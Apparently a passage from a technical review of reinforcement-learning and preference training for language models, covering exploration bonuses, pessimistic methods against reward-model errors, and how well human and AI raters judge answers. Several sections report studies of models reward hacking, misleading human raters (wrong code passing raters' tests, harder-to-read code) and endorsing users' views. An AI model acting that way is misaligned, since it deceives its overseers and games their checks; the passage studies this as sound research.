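In *Select and Improve* (2026), models worked through chains of small algebra problems in which each answer fed into the next. Reinforcement learning extended the skill to longer chains only if the starting model had already seen two-part examples. Without them it brought no improvement, even though the model could solve each part separately. The paper acknowledges that this is in tension with Yuan and colleagues' result.

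*Compositional Self-Improvement* (2026) reports a similar result for chains of four string functions. Reinforcement learning alone stayed below 3% accuracy. Training first on worked combinations brought accuracy to about 40%, and reinforcement learning then raised it to about 50% with half as much training text in total. As the coverage argument predicts, when correct answers are too rare to earn any reward, something else has to make them more common before reinforcement learning can help.

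A stronger model can also provide the head start. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) finds the problems at the edge of what a model can solve, gives the model a teacher's guidance on them, and then applies reinforcement learning. This raised both pass@1 and pass@256 for Qwen, Llama and DeepSeek models. But the new reasoning came from the teacher, so the result isn't evidence that a model can find such reasoning by exploring.

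Combining known steps also falls short of the ingenious idea in the thought experiment. *OMEGA* (2025) tested models on mathematics problems that required a different strategy from those they had practised. Reinforcement learning improved performance on familiar kinds of problem, but accuracy on the problems that required a different strategy stayed near zero in most settings. A long enough combination of known steps may be an original idea, as in many proofs, but the experiments on strings and circuits involve short combinations under rules the researchers chose.

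### Why training loses answers it once had

Yue and colleagues suggest that weak exploration may keep trained models within the starting model's limits. Song, Kempe and Munos (2025), in *Outcome-based Exploration for LLM Reasoning*, studied how the narrowing happens. They tracked every answer a model gave during training and compared the number of problems it solved with the number the starting model solved in as many samples. The model in training solved problems faster at first, but eventually it had solved fewer than the starting model.

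The variety of answers fell on unsolved problems as well as solved ones. When every answer to a problem is wrong, GRPO favors none of them, so the problem produces no learning signal and the model should keep answering it as the starting model did. But as the model learned to settle on one answer to the problems it had solved, it began to do the same on the others. A model can therefore lose a rare correct answer even if no reward ever counted against it.

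### Rewarding answers that the model has not tried

Song and colleagues counter this with a bonus based on the final answer. They noticed that even over many samples, a model gives fewer than 50 different answers to a typical mathematics problem, so a program can count them. If the model has given an answer N times to a problem, the bonus for that answer is 1/√N. The version that worked best overall subtracts a constant from this. If the constant is ½, for example, the bonus falls to zero at the answer's fourth appearance and is negative after that. Another version penalises answers repeated within the current batch, without counting earlier ones.

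The comparison with ordinary GRPO used Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B. The table shows pass@32 on test problems after training on the harder of the two main problem sets, at the best point in each run and at the end.

| Method | Llama, best | Llama, end | Qwen, best | Qwen, end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 47.4 | 36.2 | 62.7 | 58.0 |
| Bonus for rare answers | 44.8 | 39.3 | 64.2 | 58.9 |
| Penalty for repeats | 46.9 | 41.0 | 63.1 | 59.4 |

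Both exploration methods improved the models' final results, including single-attempt scores, which rose by 1 to 5 points. But for Llama, stopping ordinary GRPO at its best point gave a higher pass@32 than either exploration method reached. Here, exploration did more to slow the loss of variety than to expand what the models could solve.

Song and colleagues tested most directly for new ability by using problems that the starting models had failed to solve in 512 attempts. For Llama, there were 996 such problems. Exploration increased the number solved during training, and it helped more here than on easier problems. But training on this set did not meaningfully improve results on the test problems, with or without exploration. This may be because a bonus for untried answers can lead a model to the right number by elimination, without the right reasoning. Song and colleagues leave the final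 answer out of the update so that the model can't earn the bonus just by learning to write unusual numbers, but a wrong derivation can still end in the right answer.

### Rewarding unfamiliar reasoning

The representation-based method that the fourth section described for choosing among finished answers can also serve as a training bonus. Tuyls and colleagues add the novelty score to the reward for correctness, so each answer to a problem earns

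1 if correct, 0 if not, + β × (novelty compared with the other answers in the group)

where β here is the strength of the bonus and not of the KL penalty. When every answer is wrong, the bonus still gives the model something to learn from, because it favours the wrong answers that least resemble the rest. Because the score covers the whole response, two different derivations can count as different even if they end in the same number.

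They trained a seven-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model with the novelty bonus and compared it with the starting model, ordinary GRPO and a method that gives extra reward to improbable correct answers. GRPO fell below the starting model at large k, as Yue and colleagues had found. The model trained with the novelty bonus matched or beat the starting model. On AIME 2024, it solved as many problems in 80 attempts as the GRPO model did in 256, and the reduction in attempts was larger on two easier benchmarks. The method that rewarded improbable answers did slightly better on AIME up to k = 64 and worse beyond that.

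This is good evidence that deliberate exploration can prevent the decline at large k. It is less certain whether exploration takes a model beyond its starting point. On one set of problems, the explorer's answers were less probable under the starting model than that model's own answers, while GRPO's were more probable. This suggests that the explorer used unfamiliar reasoning, but an improbable answer may still be to a problem the starting model could already solve. The comparison also stops at 256 attempts on a benchmark of 30 questions.

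The quality of the model's internal representations also matters. When Tuyls and colleagues used novelty only to select among finished answers, it helped strong models most and sometimes worsened the performance of the weakest, which had half a billion parameters. If this also holds in training, novelty-based exploration should become more useful as models improve.

### Moving away from the previous model

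*Exploration-Driven Optimization for Test-Time Large Language Model Reasoning* (Li, Zhuang and colleagues, 2026) adapts the kind of bonus used in XPO. Its method, EDO, lowers the probability of responses from the previous round's model rather than from the starting model, while a KL penalty still keeps the trained model close to the starting model. The paper adds the bonus to GRPO and to iterative DPO with pairs of one correct and one incorrect answer.

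With a majority vote over ten answers, EDO made only small gains over the strongest baseline: 1.0 to 1.3 points on three sets of mathematics problems, and about 1.5 points on average on five benchmarks from outside the training data. EDO is meant to produce more varied answers for the vote to draw on, but the GRPO version gained more over plain GRPO on single answers (2.6 points on average) than with voting (1.4). Majority voting also can't reveal a rare new ability, because the correct answer wins only if it is the most common.

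### Theorems that nobody had proved

In 2026, AI systems proved theorems that had been open for many years. No human had written those proofs, so they could not have been in the systems' human-written training data. These results count against the view that a model trained on human text can only repeat what people have already worked out.

New proofs don't settle the dispute between Yue et al. and Yuan et al., because a proof can go beyond human-written data without going beyond what the starting model could produce. A pretrained model might already be able to connect published ideas in a way nobody had thought of, if only once in a very large number of attempts, and a proof checker could then pick out the successful attempt. To credit reinforcement learning, researchers would have to give the starting model the same tools and the same number of attempts and see it fail. To credit deliberate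 exploration, they would also need a second training run without the exploration bonus.

### What carries over to human preferences

Preference training also narrows a model's responses, as the previous section showed. Here the narrowing happened even though the rewards were nearly always right, so a better reward model would not prevent it. Developers who train on preferences should also expect a model to lose rare good answers to prompts where it has received no useful feedback.

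The results on combining skills probably carry over in part to preference training. *Compositional Reasoning in Language Models under Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (2026) found that training on combined tasks also improves the separate skills, while training on separate skills does much less for combinations. If preference training works the same way, judging the parts of a difficult piece of work would not teach the model to put them together. Raters would have to compare complete pieces, such as whole research plans, and these are the comparisons they make least reliably.

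Choosing varied candidates before an expensive judgment should help with any kind of judge. Tuyls and colleagues tried this on computer-generated proteins, where a real test would need laboratory work. They used a structure-prediction program instead and needed an average of 7 checks to find a plausible protein, compared with 240 when picking at random.

Counting final answers doesn't work for essays or advice, which have no final answer to count. Song and colleagues limit their method to tasks with a checkable result and few possible answers.

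Pass@k assumes that one success among many failures is easy to recognise. If a judge wrongly accepts 1% of bad answers, it has about a 63% chance of accepting at least one in a set of 100. An answer that the model produces 1% of the time has the same chance of appearing in 100 samples. This is the selection problem from the fifth section. Tuyls and colleagues list exploration without verifiable rewards, and the reward hacking it could cause, as an open problem.

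## Whether a model can explore without exploiting the reward model's errors

Exploration steers a model towards responses of uncertain quality, while protection against overoptimisation steers it away from them. Suppose response A has an estimated reward of 1.0 ± 0.1 and response B has an estimated reward of 0.8 ± 0.5.

| Response | Estimate | Uncertainty | Estimate plus uncertainty | Estimate minus uncertainty |
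|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1.0 | 0.1 | 1.1 | 0.9 |
| B | 0.8 | 0.5 | 1.3 | 0.3 |

An optimistic method ranks responses by the estimate plus the uncertainty, which puts B above A, while a pessimistic method subtracts the uncertainty, which puts A above B.

Both choices can be sensible. If the errors follow normal distributions with those standard deviations, there is about a 35% chance that B is really better. A developer who found out for certain which response was better, and used it from then on, would gain an average of 0.12 of reward per answer over always using A. A developer who switched to B without finding out would lose an average of 0.2 per answer. So it makes sense to collect some labels on B before deciding whether to release it.

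A would also have won on the plain estimate here. Pessimism changes the decision when the uncertain response has the higher estimate. If B's estimate were 1.1, subtracting the uncertainty would lower it to 0.6, below A's 0.9. This caution makes sense because the top response among many candidates often ranks first because its estimate is too high (see the fifth section), and the most uncertain estimates can be too high by the largest amount.

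### Optimism while collecting labels, pessimism for release

One proposal is to be optimistic while raters are still labelling and pessimistic afterwards. During labelling, new labels tend to correct an optimistic mistake, but a pessimistic one can last forever, since the model never writes B and nobody learns that it was good. Once the developer stops collecting labels, optimistic mistakes also go uncorrected, so pessimism becomes the safer choice.

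Value-incentivised preference optimisation (VPO), the method of Cen and colleagues, expresses both principles by giving the exploration bonus from the sixth section a sign, s. It fits the rewards by minimising

label loss − s × α × (highest value that the training objective can reach)

where α sets the strength of the extra term. The sign s is +1 while new labels are coming in and −1 when the developer has only a fixed set.

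Suppose that the labels leave two reward models equally plausible. Both give A a reward of 1.0, but one gives B 1.3 and the other gives it 0.3. Ignoring the KL penalty, the highest reachable value is 1.3 under the first and 1.0 under the second. With s = +1, training favours the reward model that rates B highly, and the language model writes B. With s = −1, it favours the other one, and the language model writes A. (VPO avoids the free constant that Li and colleagues criticised by making the rewards average zero under a fixed policy.)

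In DPO's form, the extra term is s × αβ × the average of log π(y) over responses from that fixed policy. Training makes those responses less likely when s = +1, much as XPO does, and more likely when s = −1, which amounts to imitating them.

Cen and colleagues tested the pessimistic version on multiple-choice science questions with three language models. DPO's accuracy fell markedly after 1,000 training steps and kept falling, while VPO's held steady. Each pair set the right answer against a wrong one, so every label was correct. The result is evidence that VPO protects against errors from what the labels leave out, but the test didn't include wrong labels. The group tested the optimistic version separately, on other tasks and models, so the experiments don't show that a model can explore with the optimistic version and then finish safely with the pessimistic one.

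### Imitating the chosen responses

If the fixed policy consists of the responses that raters preferred, pessimistic VPO becomes DPO plus an ordinary imitation loss on those responses. Other researchers had already tried this combination as a practical fix. *Provably Mitigating Overoptimization in RLHF* (Liu, Lu and colleagues, 2024) derives it from a worst-case argument. The reward model is assumed to fit the labels but rate the language model's responses as low as possible, and the language model does as well as it can against that reward model.

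Their smallest example has three responses, a, b and c, with rewards of 1, 0.5 and 0. The starting model gives them probabilities of 45%, 45% and 10%, and in the only labeled comparison, a beats b. DPO's loss depends only on the ratio between a and b, so a model that never writes b has a perfect loss even if it writes a half the time and the worthless c the other half. Adding log π(a) to the objective makes writing a every time the only solution. Raising β would not have the same effect, since β changes the size of each label's update but not its direction.

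Liu and colleagues report that the combination beat DPO on standard chat benchmarks and greatly reduced DPO's tendency to make the chosen responses less likely. But their guarantee assumes that the set of possible reward models is convex or nearly so, which roughly means that the average of any two is also in the set. Language models don't satisfy this assumption, and *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization* (Huang, Zhan and colleagues, 2024) shows that the method can fail without it.

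In their example, a safe response has a reward of ½, a bad one has a reward of 0, and two rare ones have rewards of 1 and 0. Suppose that the labels include neither rare response and that training can choose between only two reward models, one for each way of assigning the rewards of 1 and 0 to the rare responses. Both fit the labels equally well and offer the same highest value, so a pessimistic term can't separate them. Training picks one arbitrarily, and the language model may learn to give the rare response whose reward is 0. Training can't choose a cautious reward model that rates both rare responses at ½, the average of the two possibilities.

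XPO does not need this assumption, even though its bonus is nearly the same term with the opposite sign. Huang and colleagues call this contrast surprising. It means the optimistic half of VPO's formula has stronger theoretical support than the pessimistic half.

### Capping how much more common a response can become

Huang and colleagues' own remedy, chi-squared preference optimisation, changes how DPO reads a reward from the model's probabilities. Where DPO uses β log(π/π₀), the new method uses

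β × (π/π₀ + log(π/π₀))

When training makes a response much more common, the ratio π/π₀ is far larger than its logarithm, so the ratio grows roughly in proportion to the reward instead of exponentially. With a reward range of 1 and β = 0.05, the KL solution can multiply a response's probability by up to 485 million, and the chi-squared version by at most about 21.

The ratio is a good thing to penalise because it indicates how far the reward model's accuracy carries over to a new policy. Up to a constant, Huang and colleagues prove that

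error on the new model's responses ≤ error on the labelled responses × √(average of π/π₀)

where the average is over the new model's responses, and the labelled ones come from the starting model. For a model that always gives a one-in-a-million response, the average ratio is a million, so the error could be 1,000 times as large. The KL divergence of such a model is only 13.8, which makes the move look much safer than it is.

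Suppose the starting model in the four-response example produces the safe response 50% of the time, the bad one 40% and each rare one 5%, and that training has selected the wrong reward model. At β = 0.1, the DPO solution produces the worthless rare response 94% of the time and has a true reward of 0.03. The chi-squared solution produces it 26% of the time and has a true reward of 0.36, compared with 0.30 for the starting model. DPO would do better with a larger β, but its true reward never exceeds about 0.34.

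The group also trained a one-billion-parameter model to summarise Reddit posts, with GPT-4o as the judge. The table shows percentage win rates against a baseline.

| β | Passes through the labels | Chi-squared | DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 1 | 56.5 | 55.8 |
| 0.05 | 2 | 56.1 | 50.3 |
| 0.05 | 4 | 48.0 | 38.0 |
| 0.005 | 1 | 50.6 | 14.7 |
| 0.005 | 2 | 52.8 | 3.4 |
| 0.005 | 4 | 51.6 | 0.5 |

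Performance declined far less with chi-squared preference optimisation when the settings were bad. With a standard setup (the first row), the difference is well within the margin of error, so the method did not clearly raise the peak. Some of the benefit comes from the model changing less, since at the same β the chi-squared model stayed much closer to the starting model.

### Penalising disagreement

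An ensemble measures uncertainty more directly. A common penalty subtracts the standard deviation of the members' scores from their average. In the third section's table of five candidates, response C had scores of 3, −1, 3 and −1. Double Thompson sampling favored trying it, but the penalty lowers its average score from 1 to −1. Response A stays at 2 because every member gave it that score.

An ensemble of reward models works only if its members make different mistakes. In *Helping or Herding?*, Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) pretrained five language models from scratch with different random seeds and fine-tuned each one five times, which gave 25 reward models per task and size. All 25 were about equally accurate on held-out labels, but two reward models from different pretraining runs disagreed more than half the time about which of 16 responses was best. Reward models from the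 same run tended to overrate the same responses, so an ensemble built from a single run is overconfident.

Both kinds of ensemble did better than a single reward model, and ensembles whose members were pretrained separately did best. Neither kind eliminated reward hacking. Summaries became too short when the reward was for factual accuracy and too wordy when it was for quality. Assistants overused stock answer formats. In one case, every member of the ensemble gave a good score to a long reply that didn't answer the question.

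*Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (2026) reports such a failure. The reward came from several language models' judgments of a model's solutions, without using the correct answers. Accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, improved at first, then declined while the reward kept rising. The same had happened with a single evaluator, and using several made the reward smoother but didn't prevent the collapse.

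### Keeping only what every member accepts

The guarantee for chi-squared preference optimisation assumes that the labelled responses came from the starting model, and the one for the imitation loss assumes that they cover some known policy well. Developers often use responses from other companies' models, whose probabilities they can't compute. PEPO, a 2026 method from Barla and colleagues, doesn't need those probabilities. It splits the labels into separate subsets and trains a small add-on to the language model on each subset, using a slightly more cautious version of DPO. To answer a prompt, the finished system weights each response by the lowest probability that any of the resulting models gives it, after a correction that puts the models on a common scale.

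| Response | Member 1 | Member 2 | Lowest | After rescaling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 40% | 40% | 40% | 80% |
| B | 60% | 10% | 10% | 20% |
| C | 0% | 50% | 0% | 0% |

To sample from the last column, the system can draw a response from one member and accept it with a probability equal to the lowest figure for that response divided by that member's figure. In this example, it accepts half the draws. It needs more draws when the members disagree more, and Barla and colleagues suggest that a system could answer "I do not know" after too many rejections. They used a faster approximation for their larger experiments, which applies the rule to each piece of text in turn.

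They compared the methods on AlpacaEval 2, using labels on responses from a mix of models, including GPT-4. The table gives each method's win rate over the starting model, measured at the method's best point in training.

| Starting model | PEPO | Chi-squared | DPO with imitation loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion | 76.1 | 70.7 | 69.7 |
| Mistral, 7 billion | 87.2 | 82.8 | 72.4 |

PEPO's lead is several times the standard error, but some of it may come from combining several models, which often helps even without pessimism. An ensemble of two or three members was enough to stop the decline that DPO showed after its first few passes through the labels. Adding more members lowered performance on two of the models, since each member then had fewer labels to learn from.

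The theoretical guarantee is much weaker than these results. It covers only a finite list of prompts and responses, and the number of labels it requires grows with the square of the number of responses. PEPO also produces a sampling procedure instead of a single trained network. Barla and colleagues therefore recommend it only for the last step of training, where the proposed resolution would apply pessimism.

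### Whether pessimism keeps what exploration finds

Switching from optimism to pessimism could lose the discoveries made through exploration. Suppose exploration finds the one-in-a-million answer from the first section, which has a reward advantage of 1. If the developer then applies chi-squared preference optimisation at β = 0.05 and measures the probability ratio against the starting model, the answer becomes only about 18 times as common, or one in 55,000. Making it the usual answer would require a β of around a millionth, which would remove the protection against the reward model's errors everywhere else.

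The developer could instead measure the ratio against the models that took part in exploration. If they already give the answer a fifth of the time, it needs to become only five times as common, which the cap allows. This also fits the theory better, because those models supplied the labelled responses. But any bad habit they picked up during exploration would also become part of the new reference, and the penalty would then discourage training from removing it.

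A newly discovered response also needs enough labels to still look better after the pessimistic stage subtracts the uncertainty from its estimated advantage. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, a response whose reward is 0.5 higher than a familiar one's needs about 17 direct comparisons before its estimated advantage typically exceeds the uncertainty. An advantage of 0.1 needs about 400. Labels on similar responses would count towards these totals. An exploration method that moves on as soon as it finds a promising answer may collect too little evidence for the pessimistic stage to keep that answer.

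Optimism and a conservative penalty can also be combined. Wu and colleagues prove that their uncertainty bonus works with a broad family of penalties, including a mixture of KL and chi-squared like the one Huang and colleagues' method is based on. But the theorem compares the learned model with the best policy under the same penalty. With the chi-squared mixture, that policy may still seldom give an excellent answer that was rare to begin with.

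### The nearest experiments to a direct test

A direct test would train several models with different amounts of exploration and compare the reward model's score with an independent measure of quality as each model moved away from the starting model. More exploration should narrow the gap between the two measures if it corrects the reward model's errors, and widen the gap if it mainly finds errors to exploit.

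Cen and colleagues come close to this in a toy problem where the true rewards are known. They had a program choose repeatedly among ten options, with and without the optimistic term, and averaged the results over 50 runs. With a suitable α, the optimistic version earned slightly less true reward over the first 100 rounds and more in the long run, as the resolution predicts. But the labels were right on average, and the program could represent every possible set of rewards, so the kind of lasting errors that cause reward hacking could not arise.

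Cen and colleagues also varied the strength of exploration in a small version of Google's PaLM 2 that summarised Reddit posts, with a larger version supplying the labels. The win rate over the starting model fluctuated more with α at 0.1 than at 0.01, but the model with more exploration did better in direct comparisons with online DPO. The researchers suspect that more varied data delayed learning at first. The fluctuations could also have come from the model exploiting an error in the reward until new labels corrected it. Plotting the reward alongside an independent measure of quality could distinguish these explanations, but the researchers report only win rates.

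On AlpacaEval 2, a seven-billion-parameter model trained with VPO had length-corrected scores of 22.5, 21.8 and 22.2 over three rounds. The corresponding DPO scores, which come from another group's paper, were 20.5, 22.1 and 22.2. Exploration did no visible harm on this benchmark, but its initial advantage was gone by the third round.

AERO's lead over online DPO (see the third section) is somewhat more reassuring, because it remained under a separate judge and so didn't come only from fitting one rater's quirks. But that comparison covers only finished models, so it can't show whether exploration narrowed the gap between reward and quality during training.

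### When the uncertainty estimate is wrong

The scheme depends on the reward model being uncertain where it is likely to be wrong. Suppose it rates B at 1.3, give or take 0.05, when the true reward is 0.3. B beats A whether one adds or subtracts the uncertainty. Raters can correct this mistake during collection only if they see B. Infomax would tend to send them other pairs because the ensemble's members agree about B. The language model could then keep writing B while raters labelled other pairs. Sending raters some pairs at random would guard against this.

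The opposite error, where the reward model underrates a response, is harder to catch. If the reward model rates B at 0.3, give or take 0.05, and the true reward is 1.3, neither principle selects B. Random pairs would rarely help, because the language model is unlikely to write B. An exploration bonus based on rarity, such as XPO's, might still lead it to write B by chance.

The evidence is mixed on whether an ensemble's uncertainty reflects its actual errors. *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (2026) cites a 2022 study by Gleave and Irving in which the two were only weakly related, and choosing labels by uncertainty did no better than choosing at random. Gleave and Irving attributed this partly to the ensemble's members being fine-tuned versions of one language model. DeepMind's ensembles also share one language model, yet selecting pairs by their disagreement saved labels. A selection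 rule that does better than chance is enough to save labels, but the same uncertainty estimate can still be unsafe to rely on at release, because a single habit that every member overrates can spoil the finished model.

Even perfectly calibrated uncertainty estimates don't help when the labels repeat the same error. Suppose raters choose a confident wrong answer over a hesitant correct one 60% of the time. The Bradley-Terry formula then gives the wrong answer a reward 0.41 higher than the correct one.

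| Labels on this comparison | Estimated advantage | Uncertainty | Advantage minus uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.41 | 0.65 | −0.24 |
| 1,000 | 0.41 | 0.06 | 0.34 |

A pessimistic method rejects the wrong answer when it has ten labels but accepts it when it has 1,000, because the estimate is still wrong but no longer uncertain. Exploration speeds this up by collecting labels on unfamiliar answers until the uncertainty is gone. Splitting the labels between ensemble members, as PEPO does, doesn't help, since every subset contains the same bias. To keep rejecting the wrong answer, a pessimistic method would also have to account for uncertainty about whether the raters are right, which none of the methods above estimates.

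## Whether people can recognise answers better than they could write

Whether a model can improve beyond its starting data depends on raters choosing the better of two answers they could not have written themselves. If they choose the worse one, finding the better one does not help. How well people judge depends heavily on the task, and on whether the model has learned from earlier judgments like theirs.

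### What makes an answer easy to check

Dwaracherla and colleagues compare rating to NP-complete problems, whose solutions are easy to check. A proposed tour of many cities, for example, is easy to check because it contains everything needed to calculate its length, and the calculation is quick, the same for everyone and unaffected by how persuasively someone presents the tour. Formal proofs have the same advantages. A proof checker accepts a proof only if every step follows from fixed rules, so people can rely on a proof they could never have found, as long as they stated the theorem correctly.

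A program with tests is a weaker example of an answer that is easier to check than to write, because the tests cover only some of the possible inputs. A long research report or a business strategy is weaker still. A reader has to look up the sources, notice what is missing and decide how much each fault matters, and a strategy may take years to succeed or fail. The ease of checking solutions to NP-complete problems is no evidence that judging a report or strategy is easier than writing one.

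Even in engineering, experts agree less when checking requires more judgement. In *EngTrace* (2025), which tests models on engineering problems, experts judged the final answers and the steps. Their agreement was 0.966 on final answers and 0.781 on steps, on a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect.

### Raters misled after preference training

The classic evidence that preference training can make answers harder to judge comes from small models. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024), Wen, Zhong and colleagues trained two seven-billion-parameter models, one to answer questions about long passages and one to write programs. They paid 35 experienced readers and 10 programming students to judge answers from before and after training, without telling them which were which. The readers had three minutes per answer and the students had ten.

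Raters approved the trained models' answers 6 to 14 percentage points more often, but the answers were hardly more often correct. The table shows how often raters misjudged an answer and how often they accepted a wrong one.

| Task and source of reward | Misjudged, before | After | Wrong but accepted, before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, judgments of similar arguments | 42.9% | 58.5% | 41.0% | 65.1% |
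| Reading, votes from a public chatbot site | 40.8% | 48.2% | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programming, two simple tests | 31.3% | 45.7% | 29.6% | 47.9% |

In the first row, raters ended up doing worse than if they had tossed a coin.

The programming task shows how this can happen. In a pilot study, raters had mostly judged programs by writing two or three simple tests, so Wen and colleagues rewarded the model for passing the two simplest tests for each problem. After training, its wrong programs could pass all the tests raters wrote, even though it had never seen them. Its code was also harder to read, which made raters rely on tests even more. The reward caused the problem, because when true correctness was the reward instead, the models became more accurate and misled raters far less often.

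The time limit probably exaggerated the effect on the reading task. The passages averaged about 5,000 tokens, which take roughly a quarter of an hour to read, so raters had time to read only about a fifth of each. Wen and colleagues didn't test how the result changes with more time or more skilled raters, but they point out that people who vote on public sites may spend only a minute on an evaluation.

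### Why more votes don't correct a shared mistake

Suppose each rater picks the better of two answers 70% of the time. If their mistakes are independent, the majority of five raters is right 84% of the time, and the majority of 101 is almost never wrong. But raters could also average 70% by being right 80% of the time on four fifths of pairs and only 30% of the time on the rest, where the worse answer is more persuasive. Or one kind of answer could fool all of them on 30% of pairs, and they could all be right on the rest.

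| Raters voting | Independent mistakes | Misleading fifth | All fooled on 30% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 70% | 70% | 70% |
| 5 | 84% | 79% | 70% |
| 101 | over 99.9% | 80% | 70% |

In the middle column, adding raters makes the majority vote less accurate on the misleading pairs. A single rater picks the wrong answer 70% of the time, a majority of five does so 84% of the time, and a majority of 101 almost always does.

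A reward model combines labels in a similar way, even if only one person judges each pair, because it learns what raters tend to prefer across many similar pairs. Training on enough labels can therefore remove most of the noise but none of the bias that raters share. The misleading fraction will also rise above a fifth, because reinforcement learning makes persuasive but worse answers more common.

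A majority vote among real raters improves accuracy less than it would if their errors were independent. In *Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025), 475 paid raters used online research to decide whether 1,918 sentences written by Google's Gemini were accurate. Single ratings were right 75.1% of the time. A majority vote, with an average of 5.5 ratings per sentence, was right 80.6% of the time, whereas a majority vote of five independent raters with the same individual accuracy would be right about 90% of the time.

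That shortfall doesn't prove that the raters shared a bias. If they knew the answer for half the sentences and guessed on the rest, they would also average 75%, and voting wouldn't help. Guessing does much less harm to training than a shared mistake, because it doesn't teach the reward model to score the wrong answer higher.

Chi, Ganesan and colleagues (2026) found a clearer case of a shared blind spot in *What Users Cannot See*. They collected about 9,000 GPT-5.6 replies to people venting or asking for advice on Reddit. Two clinically trained raters noted when a reply endorsed the user's view of what had happened or who was to blame. Lay raters, judging by majority vote, caught only 60% of the endorsements that both trained raters found.

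The model endorsed users' views more often when told to act as a friend than as a therapist, but lay raters found its responses in the two roles about equally helpful and desirable. Training on the raters' preferences would therefore do little to discourage endorsement. Chi and colleagues think endorsement could make conflicts worse, but they didn't test this.

### Experts and long answers

Using experts doesn't guarantee agreement. For Hwang, Naik and colleagues (2026), in *Deep Research, Shallow Evaluation*, five experts with graduate degrees ranked research reports that AI systems had written about computer science. Ranking three reports took 45 to 50 minutes. Two experts gave the same verdict on a pair of reports, allowing for ties, only 55% of the time. (The paper says that this rises to 82.9% with half credit when only one expert called a tie. That can't be right as described, since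 half credit for every disagreement would give 77.5%.)

Some of the disagreement arose because the experts valued different things. One expert's rankings mostly followed how relevant and complete the reports were, while another cared more about whether citations supported the claims. Agreement was also lower when the systems were close in quality. This is a problem for exploration, because a model that is already good will mostly produce answers that are close in quality.

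Experts and ordinary users also disagree. In *Search Arena* (2025), which collected more than 12,000 votes on answers from models with web search, three experts checked 100 comparisons. Excluding ties, they agreed with the users' votes 68% of the time, compared with the 50% expected by chance. The votes record what users liked and may not reflect accuracy. *What Wins a Vote?* (2026) makes the same point about the about 137,000 decisive votes on a French government-backed site.

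Presentation can sway some raters more than others, so choosing raters carefully can reduce some biases, including those involving citations. According to *SciArena* (2025), Search Arena's users preferred answers with more references, whether or not the references were attached to the right claims. Users of SciArena, which covers questions about scientific literature, clearly preferred correctly attributed citations, and the number of citations affected their votes much less. *On the Role of Citations in Preference Data* (2026) estimated that citations that didn't match the reference list lowered an answer's win rate with human judges by about 10 percentage points.

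### Whether assistance restores accuracy

If people can't judge an answer on their own, another model might help them, for example by writing a critique. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) cites earlier studies in which critiques written by models helped people find flaws in summaries and code, although the models sometimes invented problems.

People who talk to a model often defer to it. In *Confirmation bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) gave 192 people difficult questions about law, medicine and the grammar of an invented language. The participants could question a model that was right about 75% of the time. Their accuracy rose from about 55% to 71%, but they would have done better by always accepting the model's answer. Reading arguments for both answers beforehand made no significant difference overall, though it helped when the model was wrong. In a second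 study, people who researched a model's answers online became more confident in them, even when the answers were wrong.

Jain and colleagues tested which kinds of help avoid this. They built an AI fact-checker, selected the 280 sentences it was least sure about, and showed different raters different parts of its work. Search results with quoted evidence raised the accuracy of single ratings from 69.3% to 73.3%. Splitting each sentence into separate claims and explaining the reasoning for each didn't significantly improve accuracy. When raters also saw the fact-checker's verdict, they were much more accurate where it was right, but less accurate than unaided raters where it was wrong. Showing raters an argument for each verdict, as in a short debate, didn't help.

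By a later round, the pool of raters had more practice, and unaided accuracy on the full set of sentences had risen from 75.1% to 82.7%. Evidence no longer helped these raters on the hard sentences, and seeing the fact-checker's full output, including its verdict and confidence, made them less accurate.

Debate did better in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026). Participants chose between a true and a false statement about an unfamiliar scientific or technological development, read a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, and chose again. The researchers had arranged for about half of the participants to begin with a false belief about the topic. Accuracy rose from 41.3% before the debate to 57.6% after it. When participants instead questioned a single adviser, who argued for the false statement half of the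 time, accuracy did not change significantly (51.3% before and 48.8% after).

Debate corrected some false beliefs but did not make people reliable judges. Judging from the percentages, the debate condition had about 92 participants, too few to show that 57.6% accuracy is better than chance. Combining votes and giving more weight to confident participants raised accuracy to 65.3%, but letting groups discuss the debate did not improve accuracy.

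### The case for AI raters, and its limit

AI raters are cheap and can already be more accurate than the people available to do the rating. Jain and colleagues' fact-checker was right 87.7% of the time, compared with 80.6% for the majority vote of unaided people. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025), after a debate about COVID-19 claims, AI judges that imitated people with particular backgrounds and beliefs were 78.5% accurate, compared with 70.1% for human judges. Two AI judges agreed well with Chi and colleagues' clinically trained raters about the endorsements that lay raters often missed.

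There is also some direct evidence that a model trained with an AI judge can outperform the judge. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, trained a Gemini 2.5 Flash-class model on mathematics problems, using the smaller Flash Lite as a fixed judge that never saw the correct answers. The judge itself solved 66.7% of the test problems. The model started slightly below that and peaked at 72.6%.

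This supports the idea that judging answers is easier than writing them, at least in mathematics. But the trained model was also the more capable of the two, and a rough signal may have been enough to bring out what it could already do. It reached 77.3% when rewarded for correct answers.

After accuracy peaked, the judge's scores kept rising while the model's accuracy fell, because the model had learned which wrong solutions the judge would accept. Kenton and colleagues also trained the model to act as a critic, arguing against each solution before the judge decided. Accuracy then peaked at 74.7% and stayed high for much longer. But the critic could exploit the judge too. In early experiments without a word limit, its critiques became very long and it won on almost every problem. The researchers had to limit critiques to 150 words, which also stops a critic from explaining a complicated error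 in full.

A weak AI judge may not benefit from debate. In Carro and colleagues' experiments, debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 84.9% to 90.4%, but the accuracy of a small Gemma model fell from 72.3% to 47.5%. Most of the other AI judges showed no significant improvement.

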